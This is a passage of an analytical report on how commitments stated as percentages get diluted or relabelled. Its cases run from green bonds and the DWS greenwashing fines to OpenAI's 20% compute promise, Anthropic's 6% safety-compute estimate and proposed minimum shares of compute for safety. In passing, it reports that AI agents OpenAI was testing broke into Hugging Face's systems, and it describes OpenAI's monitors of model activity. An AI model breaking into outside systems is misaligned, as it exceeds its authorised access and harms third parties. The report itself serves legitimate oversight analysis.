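The usual penalty is an interest rate increase of 0.25 percentage points. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* reports that critics consider this too small to matter to borrowers or investors. In Euromoney's *Will complacent SLB structures wreck the market?*, a Crédit Agricole banker who was asked why everyone uses 0.25 answered in effect that it is the standard because it is the standard. An HSBC banker pointed out in the same article that some companies' ten-year borrowing costs had risen from 3% to 5%. For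 those companies, the same penalty had shrunk from a twelfth of the interest bill to a twentieth.

Suppose a company borrows €500 million for ten years through a bond whose target is checked at the end of year seven. If the company misses the target, it pays an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest, or €1.25 million, in each of the last three years, for a total of €3.75 million. Suppose also that investors liked the promise enough to accept an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower from the start. That saves the company €500,000 a year, or €5 million over ten years, so it can miss the target and still come out €1.25 million ahead.

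Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, found real cases of this kind by comparing such bonds with ordinary ones from the same companies. Investors usually accepted a lower return than on the ordinary bonds. Some issuers saved more than the largest penalty they could face, which Kölbel and Lambillon call a "free lunch", and could also reduce the penalty by repaying early. Lefournier (2023) argues instead that these bonds cost companies the same as ordinary ones. If so, there is no free lunch, but the bond also gives the company little reason to try harder. Lefournier adds that a large penalty would suit neither the issuer nor the investors. A fund that buys a climate bond would, awkwardly, earn more when the company pollutes more.

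The early-repayment clause matters most if a company expects to miss its target. In the example, a company that repays the bond at the end of year seven avoids the whole penalty and keeps the €3.5 million it has saved by then, less any fee for early repayment. The research firm BNEF examined 111 of these bonds and found that companies could repay a quarter of them before any penalty began, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*. Some contracts also let the company adjust its target after selling the bond. IFR's *KPI dodgers* describes the same worry about loans, which borrowers can refinance before the lender tests the target.

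BNEF's Maia Godemer reports in *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact* that issuance of these bonds fell by 21% in a year and that they make up only 4% of the $6.4 trillion of sustainable debt issued so far.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the companies' emissions. *The Economics of Sustainability Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that companies cut their carbon about seven percentage points a year faster after issuing a sustainability-linked bond than companies that issued none. That is a large difference for such a weak penalty, which probably did not cause all of it. A company that already plans to close its coal plants has good reason to sell a bond that rewards it for doing so. The reduction is still real, and a public target may make the plan harder to drop.

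### The DWS penalties

Regulators have punished some green claims, most prominently those of DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset management arm. Its former sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, alleged that DWS's annual report overstated how much money it managed with "ESG integration", meaning that its analysts weighed ESG factors when choosing investments. DWS had fired her in March 2021, just before publishing the report, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS $19 Million Following Greenwashing Investigation*.

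The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with DWS's US subsidiary in September 2023. The penalties were $19 million for the ESG claims and $6 million for weak controls on money laundering, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), though some accounts give only the $25 million total. The SEC found that from August 2018 until late 2021 DWS had marketed itself as a leader in ESG without properly following its own ESG policy. Analysts and their supervisors had resisted having their compliance monitored and documented, so the firm checked it inconsistently, according to Arnold & Porter's *ESG Whistleblowing and Compliance* (2023). DWS neither admitted nor denied the findings.

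Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset manager, €25 million in April 2025, after raiding its offices in 2022 and 2024. They said its claims to be a "leader" in ESG and to have ESG in its "DNA" did not match reality. The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025) dates the advertising to between 2020 and 2023. DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant", AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reported. The fine did not affect its profit for the quarter because it had already set the money aside, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025).

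Fixler complained about a number, but neither penalty was for publishing a false one. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG* points out that the SEC's order alleged no material misstatement in the firm's financial disclosures or in its funds' prospectuses. The SEC could show that DWS had broken a written policy because the policy and the analysts' records both existed. Proving a total for "ESG-integrated" assets false is much harder when the firm itself decides what integration means. The outcome also depended on an insider willing to talk, since investors could not have learned from the published figure that the analysts were ignoring the policy.

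The SEC's earlier ESG penalties against asset managers were $1.5 million and $4 million, so penalties were rising, at least until 2023.

### What the ratios changed

The main argument for these ratios is comparability. Others can find errors in a ratio with a published formula, whereas a bank that calls itself green in an advertisement can mean anything. When banks complained about the denominator, for example, outsiders could recalculate the ratio and show how much the mismatch mattered. ING's *Taxonomy Disclosures*, from the year before the rule change, called the ratio useful "at a glance" but incomplete and even biased, and advised readers to look at the share of eligible assets as well.

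Supporters also point to pressure from investors. Sean Kidney of the Climate Bonds Initiative, a campaign group, told IFR that companies would stop gaming their targets if a few important investors complained loudly enough. The flow of money into funds with ESG names shows that investors care, but it also explains why managers wanted those names, and for years many investors did not look past them.

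Reported figures improved before anyone loosened the ratio. The median green asset ratio rose from 2.1% to 3.4% during 2024, and 22 of 26 banks reported an increase, according to *One year on, EU banks get greener as GARs grow*, another Risk.net article. Among companies outside finance, investment in aligned activities reached €250 billion in the second year of reporting, up 34% from 2022, and aligned turnover grew by 25%.

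Better paperwork probably explains part of that rise. A bank's loan book changes slowly because most of it consists of loans from earlier years, so new lending alone seems unlikely to explain a jump of more than half in the median ratio within twelve months. The Commission expected the ratios to become more accurate as borrowers published better data. A wind farm that existed in 2023 but whose owner completed the taxonomy forms in 2024 raises the ratio just as a new wind farm does. Banks have to report new loans separately from old ones, which shows more clearly what they are financing now, but a new loan to refinance an old wind farm still counts as new.

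## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Banks' green ratios had a published formula, but OpenAI's compute promise did not. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superintelligence alignment. It set itself four years to solve the problem and promised a share of its chips to the work. By the following May, it had closed the team, and people who knew the team's work were telling a reporter that the chips had never arrived.

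### The July 2023 wording

OpenAI made the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it announced the team and said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it set a period of four years and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for work on superintelligence alignment. The table shows what the two sentences specify.

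| Part | What OpenAI fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20% | Nothing |
| Denominator | Compute secured by July 2023 | How much that was, and whether it meant chips already running or everything under contract |
| Period | Four years, ending in July 2027 | How much to hand over in each year |
| Perimeter | The new team in one sentence, the whole problem in the other | Whose work counts |
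| Numerator | Work on aligning superintelligence | Where that work ends and ordinary safety or product work begins |
| Verifier | Nobody | Who could check, and against which records |

The words "secured to date" limit the promise most, because they mean that the 20% applies only to compute OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement. Any chips that it rented from August 2023 onwards fall outside the promise. Similarly, if the Marlows had promised to give away a fifth of their savings over four years, instead of a fifth of their income, later pay rises would not increase what they owed.

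Hardly anyone repeated those words. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That month a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The news site Quartz later wrote of "20% of its computing power". All three suggest a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had at any given time, which is a far bigger promise.

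### What a fifth of the 2023 total comes to

Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, to use at 25 units a year for four years, and so owed 20 units to alignment. Those numbers are invented, but the growth rate can come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity that the company disclosed. By that estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is roughly a fourfold increase each year, and Epoch AI expects about the same in 2026.

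The table applies fourfold growth to total use. The back-loaded column assumes that OpenAI hands over one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

| Year starting in July | Total compute used | 20 units, paid evenly | 20 units, back-loaded | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 1 (4%) | 5 (20%) |
| 2024 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2025 | 400 | 5 (1.3%) | 1 (0.3%) | 80 (20%) |
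| 2026 | 1,600 | 5 (0.3%) | 17 (1.1%) | 320 (20%) |
| All four years | 2,125 | 20 (0.9%) | 20 (0.9%) | 425 (20%) |

The promise OpenAI wrote down comes to less than 1% of four years' compute. The promise that most people heard is 21 times larger.

The difference would be smaller, but still large, with slower growth. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew more slowly than its compute, tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. If total compute use also tripled each year, from 25 units to 75, 225 and then 675, and OpenAI spread the promised compute evenly over the four years, the promise would amount to 20%, 6.7%, 2.2% and 0.7% of each year's use, and 2% of the four-year total. Twenty percent of each year's compute would be ten times as much.

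Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual companies more tentative than its usual data, and they describe capacity at the end of each year, not hours used. They also exclude the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%. These problems matter much less than the vagueness of "secured". If OpenAI had already signed contracts in July 2023 for half of the compute it would use by 2027, the promise would come to 10% of the four-year total. It seems unlikely that OpenAI had signed for that much, because it has since added Google and Amazon as suppliers.

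If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was about what it had running at the end of that year, a fifth of it was 20,000 H100s. By the end of 2025, those chips would have been 1.2% of OpenAI's total. If the promise had covered 20% of OpenAI's compute as it grew, it would have required 340,000 chips by then, more than three times everything the company had two years earlier. A company seems unlikely to make that promise casually. But 20,000 chips was still a lot for a team that had about 25 people when it closed, or about 800 chips per person.

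The table also shows how much a company gains by waiting. Handing over all 20 units would have taken 80% of OpenAI's compute in the first year, but takes 1.3% in the fourth.

### The team's account

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the rest of the team to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, then reported in Fortune that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute, according to six people familiar with the team. They said the team got its chips from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

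Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. The sources said managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor the company responded to Fortune's questions.

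One source said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If those are all shares of the same total, the first schedule delivers four times as much compute as the second. The "1% or 2%" was the source's example of a possible reading of the promise, and Kahn gives no figure for the share the team received.

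All six sources were anonymous and close to the team, and Kahn cites no internal documents. Chips were probably scarce across OpenAI, and most research teams would say they needed more. But the sources agreed on the main point, and some risked losing their shares if OpenAI found out they had talked. Its exit agreements at the time threatened to take equity from former staff who criticised the company, though Altman said it had never enforced the clause.

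Leike publicly supported part of this account. In posts after he resigned, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had co-written the promise and was well placed to know whether the company had kept it. In the posts that Kahn quotes, he complains of a shortage but does not mention the 20%.

Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days and Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. But another source said the team had these problems from the beginning. If that is right, the failure had little to do with the boardroom fight, and OpenAI announced the 20% without ever budgeting for it.

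The team kept asking for extra chips, which suggests that the shortage was not just a planned slow start. A slow start would have been reasonable, because OpenAI's announcement planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person before using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work, so the team would have needed most of its chips late. But one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

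### The answer to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published, they first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what the actual percentage was. The senators also left out "secured to date", although a footnote linked to the original announcement.

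Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company was keeping its promise, as NDTV (2024) reported. His letter described a commitment of at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" to AI safety over "a multi-year period". Kwon wrote that it had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. In that passage he gave no schedule, no list of steps and no percentage spent so far. Altman posted a shorter version on X the next day, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". It left out "secured" and gave no time period.

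Kwon had a point about the team. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it did not plainly reserve the compute for the team's 25 people. But those teams were supposed to contribute to aligning superintelligence. In the same announcement, OpenAI listed its other safety work, on problems such as misuse, disinformation, bias and users' overreliance on ChatGPT, and described the new team's work as "in addition to" it. Kwon's letter counted all of this work toward the 20%. The period had also changed from four years to "multi-year", which has no end date.

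The change fits what Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had written in reply to Leike in May. They described an approach to safety that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical work for much more powerful ones. A company could sincerely believe in that approach, but it isn't what OpenAI promised compute for in 2023.

OpenAI and its critics still disagree about who was to receive the compute, and neither has published a figure for what any group received. Both accept that the promise covered compute secured by July 2023, so neither defends the public's version of the promise.

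### Relabelling, ambiguity or a plain miss

If OpenAI made the promise to the Superalignment team, it missed it, unless all six of Kahn's sources are wrong. The team no longer exists, so it cannot receive the rest of the compute.

If OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, no matter who did the work, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is keeping the promise, because it has not said how much compute it has provided or which work counts. The deadline is July 2027, and on the table's assumptions OpenAI could still provide almost all of the remaining compute with about 1% of its compute in the final year, so it would be wrong to call this version of the promise broken.

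If OpenAI promised the compute to AI safety in general, it has probably kept the promise or will do so without trying. The target is small compared with the compute the company now uses, and ordinary safety testing of its products would count towards it.

Of the three responses, relabelling is the hardest to show in OpenAI's case, because it changes a reported figure and OpenAI never reported one. Italy had to send NATO a number, so outsiders could at least ask what was in it. OpenAI's letter widened the category but gave no figure for what was in it. In the three-response model, a reporter with vague definitions and a weak penalty closes most of the gap on paper. OpenAI didn't need to do even that, because no one could make it publish a share. Many European banks similarly stopped reporting a ratio that made them look bad when their supervisor let them.

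The ambiguity was probably unintentional. The announcement names Leike and Sutskever, who stood to receive the chips and so had good reason to want a promise without loopholes. They seem to have expected their colleagues to honour the spirit of the promise. Once Sutskever had lost his influence and Leike had resigned, the company's lawyers and executives were bound only by the wording, which required very little.

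### Safety compute since the promise

OpenAI has since published a figure for safety compute, covering the monitoring it added in August 2026. That month, the company slowed some of its training after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. It also expanded the monitoring of its own models. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for this monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored".

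The 20% for monitoring is a share of only the compute that OpenAI monitors. The company did not say how much of its total that is, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. The missing figure matters because OpenAI has become so large. In the table, it uses 1,600 units in the year from July 2026. Monitoring 100 of them, about 6%, for the whole year would take 20 units, which is everything it promised in 2023.

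So a single monitoring system, which OpenAI expanded because its agents had broken into another company, could satisfy the widest reading of the promise within a year. The spending would be real and probably worthwhile, but the 2023 promise would not have caused it, so counting it towards the promise would be relabelling. OpenAI did not mention the promise in its August post, so there is no sign that it has relabelled the spending.

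In the same post, OpenAI said it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research" and was moving safety and alignment work into its newly secured systems first, but it gave no numbers for either.

OpenAI already measures some of its researchers' compute use. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a September post in which OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents, and that researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. The company has also tracked the number of experiments per researcher since January 2025. So it could probably estimate roughly what share of its compute goes to safety by adding up what its alignment researchers use, although it would have to decide how to count dual-purpose work. Kahn's account of the post includes no such share.

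On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. These frameworks set out the precautions a company must take as its models become more dangerous. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for safety standards shared across companies and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

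The four-year period ends in seven months. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the 20% it has used, or what for.

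## Anthropic's 6% figure and the calls for a minimum safety share

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July. Anthropic had never promised a share for safety, whereas OpenAI had promised one but never published the share it used.

### One week in July

The estimate is one of three in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover how much of the company's research is carried out by AI systems themselves, and how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same, Constantin reported. But days before the estimates came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together, according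 to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic also published its methods so that other companies could measure themselves the same way. It told readers to expect different numbers if the companies did agree to slow down.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% estimate covers the week of 13–20 July and that AI-driven research used about 12% of the same total.

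The denominator leaves out the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller than 6%. Gan used the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its share sale to estimate that paying customers account for no more than 27% to 38% of compute spending. If the remaining 62% to 73% or more were all research, safety's share of the total would be roughly 4%. The true figure may be lower, because the company's own staff and non-paying users account for some of the remainder.

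It would be better to publish a safety figure in a prospectus than on a web page, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. Gan used both documents, taking the customers' share from the accounts but the safety share from the September measurements.

One week is also a small sample, because large training runs make research compute uneven. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute a week on research, 6 of them on safety. If it starts a training run that takes another 50 units, safety's share drops to 4%, although safety still gets 6 units. In a week with only 75 units of research in total, those 6 units make up 8%. Anthropic's 6% could be above or below its average for the year, and only repeated measurements would show which. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to publish such figures regularly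 and have auditors check them.

Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of total compute, but a count of chip-hours doesn't show what the work was for, just as payroll records didn't show HMRC what employees' work was for.

### A figure with no target attached

Anthropic had set no target, so it had little reason to relabel anything. A company that wanted a flattering number could probably have found one well above 6%, or published nothing. Anthropic volunteered a low figure, which is some evidence that it counted honestly.

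The drawback is that nobody can hold Anthropic to the 6% figure. If the share falls to 3% next year, the company will not have broken a promise.

The figure may be most useful as a baseline. If a government or a group of companies later sets a minimum share, somebody could recalculate the July 2026 figure under the new definition and see how much of any rise came from the change in definition. Italy never did this with its 2024 defence figure. But a baseline can also mislead. If Anthropic ever promised to double its safety share, an unusually low week in July 2026 would make the promise easier to keep, just as a bad year for giving would have helped the Marlows.

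According to EconoTimes, Anthropic suggested that such tracking could support a compute reserve for safety or a cap on how much compute AI research agents may use. Once a company or a government sets either, the measurements come under the pressure that Goodhart described. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measurements, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would provide the verification that OpenAI's promise lacked, although Anthropic could withdraw their access.

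### Where safety research stops

The Frascati tests separate research from routine work, but not safety research from capabilities research. A project to make a model follow instructions is as novel and uncertain under either label. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that most research will mix the two. The group also expects regulators to have trouble telling them apart, because companies know far more about their own projects than regulators do.

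Dual-purpose training is the best-known problem, but a company faces similar choices elsewhere, such as whether to count product safeguards like misuse monitoring as safety work. These safeguards make the product safer but teach little about how to control a more powerful system. In a sample disclosure, Dean and Larsen give 4% of a company's compute to such safeguards and another 4% to research that doesn't advance capabilities. A company that combined the two lines would double its reported safety share without changing how it used its compute.

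Evaluations are harder to classify. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network helps a company decide whether to release it, but engineers can also use the score to tell whether their latest training method worked. Dean and Larsen propose counting the computing used for evaluations, and for other internal use of models, as safety only when it brings no significant benefit to capabilities, which still requires somebody to judge what is significant.

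Anthropic's 12% for AI-driven research and its 6% for safety may overlap, since an AI agent can run a safety experiment. In principle, an agent's compute counts toward the project it is working on, but that rule doesn't settle how to count the compute an agent uses to repair a tool shared by the safety and training teams.

The amount of compute involved is growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and interprets METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold. If so, compute is becoming a better measure of research effort,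 because an agent uses many chips to work on a problem that a safety researcher could think about without using any.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capabilities work instead of safety work. They want a definition that slows AI progress when companies cut the activities it covers, still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions, but they reject this definition because it would leave companies no room to spend compute on safety or on giving the public access to models, which spreads power and information.

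As a compromise, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than leave capabilities work uncounted, and they ignore activities that use little compute. They would also consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety projects if experts could not agree on which projects qualify.

This rule is hard to game, but it can penalize safety work that also makes models more capable. Suppose a team finds a way to stop models from deceiving their users, and the method also makes the models better at long tasks. Under a limit on capabilities compute, that team would have to compete for chips with people who only want a stronger model. A company might then choose safety projects because they have no practical use.

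### Safety scores that track capability

An older worry was that a higher score on a safety benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare models, might not reflect any safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) investigated this without first trying to define safety. It took dozens of chat models and many safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely each benchmark's scores tracked the models' general capabilities and training compute.

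In an invented example, five models have general capability scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. On a benchmark of truthful answers they score 30, 45, 55, 75 and 90, and the correlation with capability is above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). On a benchmark of refusing dangerous requests they score 70, 55, 80, 50 and 75, and the correlation is 0.06. A company could raise its truthfulness score, but not its refusal score, just by training a bigger model, and then report the gain as progress on safety.

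Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities, which makes it easy to relabel capabilities results as safety results, just as spending can be relabelled. The paper's title calls this safetywashing. A benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, because one that measured nothing would also have a low correlation.

Using this method, an auditor could ask whether a dual-purpose project's safety gain would have happened anyway if the company had only made the model more capable. Tax economists ask a similar question about research credits. The correlations come from 2024 models and may have changed since.

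### Grades from outside

People who can't see a company's compute logs have to judge it by what it publishes. The most systematic attempt to do this is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

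None of the 37 indicators measures the share of compute or spending that goes to safety. The closest two cover technical safety research and support for outside safety researchers. Both are in the "existential safety" domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

The institute also sent the companies a survey, with a section on their safety practices and teams. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the top five in the ranking. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering is also one of the indicators, and the institute used the answers as part of its evidence. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so the survey alone could have decided fifth place.

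Outsiders can check pledges better when they can compare one published text with another. The index's reviewers needed no access to company records to notice that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

Outsiders could also count published safety papers, but the count would be a weak guide to how much compute goes to safety. The research for ten papers on small models may use less compute than one experiment on a large model, and the company chooses what to publish and what to call safety.

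### The minimum shares on offer

In 2024, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. A budget includes salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers much more than OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on.

The AI Futures Project made its proposals in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on slowing AI development. Under one proposal, the US government would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. The company would also have to use at least another 25% for safety research that it publishes, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave no more than 5% for capabilities research. The group calls its ideas tentative and offers the percentages as examples.

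These numbers have different denominators, so the table converts them to a common one. It assumes that research of all kinds takes 65% of a company's compute today, in line with Anthropic's accounts, and that companies divide research money between projects in the same proportions as chips.

| Figure | As stated | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% of research compute | 6% | 3.9% |
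| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 5% of all compute | 7.7% | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues | A third of research budgets | 33% | 22% |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum, with 70% for customers | 25% of all compute | 83% | 25% |

The AI Futures Project asks for a quarter, which is a far bigger change than the call for a third, because its plan would cut capabilities research from about 61% of the company's compute to 5%. The plan's starting minimum, however, is only a little above the 6% Anthropic measured.

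The group wants to start at 5% to test the rules at a level where little harm would follow even if companies in effect spent all of the safety compute on capabilities. If the trial produced real safety research and not too much capabilities progress, the government would raise the minimum.

To avoid having to judge what counts as safety, the group would require companies to publish. By default, a company would release the results and code from everything it ran on its safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Auditors with the full records would check that any capabilities progress was published. Suppose a training trick takes 10 units of compute to develop and is worth 15 units to a company as a secret, but only 4 once its rivals have it too. If the company must publish the trick, developing it is no longer worthwhile. A regulator then only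 has to check that the company published the work, which is far easier than working out what the work was for.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that researchers who must publish their code, as it proposes, may avoid using the company's real production systems, for fear of leaking them, and study something less relevant. Even with publication, a company short of good safety projects could fill its quota with enormous, repetitive tests that are useless to everyone, including rivals. In China, the companies with the fewest good research projects relabelled the most, and a jump from 4% to 25% would leave many companies looking for projects.

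As a fallback, the group would let companies keep their safety research private. Auditors would check what the compute was used for and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capabilities insights in its leading models. The government would then adjust the minimum accordingly.

Either way, the group expects safety compute to advance capabilities to some extent. In its forecasts, it assumes that the 25% of compute that goes to safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% of capabilities compute would, which would double the effective capabilities effort from 5% to 10%.

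The AI Futures Project says the customer minimum would be enough on its own to slow AI development. It is also easier to check, since research cited by Gan shows that a cloud provider can see whether its chips are training a model or running one. In November Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group, proposed capping capabilities research directly. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing stage of AI progress by about a year. A company could meet such a cap by serving more customers, without running any more safety experiments.

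### Who should give up the compute

Giving safety research more chips means taking them from customers or from capabilities research, and Gan's model compares these two options. In its scenario, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all of its programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way and also runs the model with 25%, but doesn't present either figure as an estimate.

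At the start, the company gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Anthropic's measure leaves out compute used for customers, so safety's share is 5/55, or 9%. A 6% share, like Anthropic's, would be 3.3% of the company's total compute.

Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces all later danger. With *s* as the safety share in per cent, the speed of learning relative to the start is

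*learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5)*

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something by watching the models it has released. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore makes learning only 21% faster overall.

Taking chips from customers worsens their service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capabilities research does, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each dangerous stage, although the company also spends longer in each one. On balance, taking a chip from capabilities research removes 25% more danger than taking one from customers. But it also delays the end of the 18 months and whatever customers gain then.

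Whether it is better to take chips from customers or from capabilities research depends on what happens to the research chips once the research is finished. If they can all serve customers at once, the customers' share jumps from 45% to 95%, and delaying that jump loses a lot of service. Taking chips from customers then removes about 35% more danger for each unit of lost service. If none of the research chips can switch, because the company built them for training and they suit nothing else, delay loses little service, and capabilities research is the better source by about a third. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5%.

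Gan adds that the answer is the opposite for a company that starts with more than 64% of its compute in capabilities research, and that Anthropic may be one, since at least 73% of its spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. In that case the compute for safety should come from capabilities research, whatever happens to the chips later. The evidence that Anthropic is above 64% is weaker than it looks, because the 73% includes safety work and the company's everyday use, and if those make up ten points, the capabilities share is only 63%. Gan's range for customers also runs up to 38%, which would leave only 62% for everything else.

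Gan then lets the regulator take a fixed amount from customers, worth about 2.1 months of their normal service. With constant shares, that raises safety from 5% to 14.8% of compute. If the company spends more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case. The rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

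Spending early is best because knowledge gained in the first months protects all the later ones. The AI Futures Project leans the other way on a related question. It objects that constant percentages provide most of their extra time early, and it would rather have that time late, when smarter AI systems could help with the safety research. Gan's result has an exception for this case, since spending early need not be best if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough as models improve. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much future AI systems will help, which nobody can yet measure.

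Laws usually set one percentage and don't change it, so Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by fixing constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. The loss is small, as long as safety work does not also advance capabilities. Gan compares the regulator's choice with the best constant shares a fully informed regulator would have picked, so the result includes the loss from missing information but not any loss from keeping the shares constant.

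Dual-purpose work weakens this result. If safety research also speeds up capabilities, it changes when each new model arrives and how much service customers lose. A regulator who learns this later may find that the chosen share causes more loss than the limit allows, or that a higher share would have stayed within the limit. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed, so cases in which a constant share causes little loss may be unusual.

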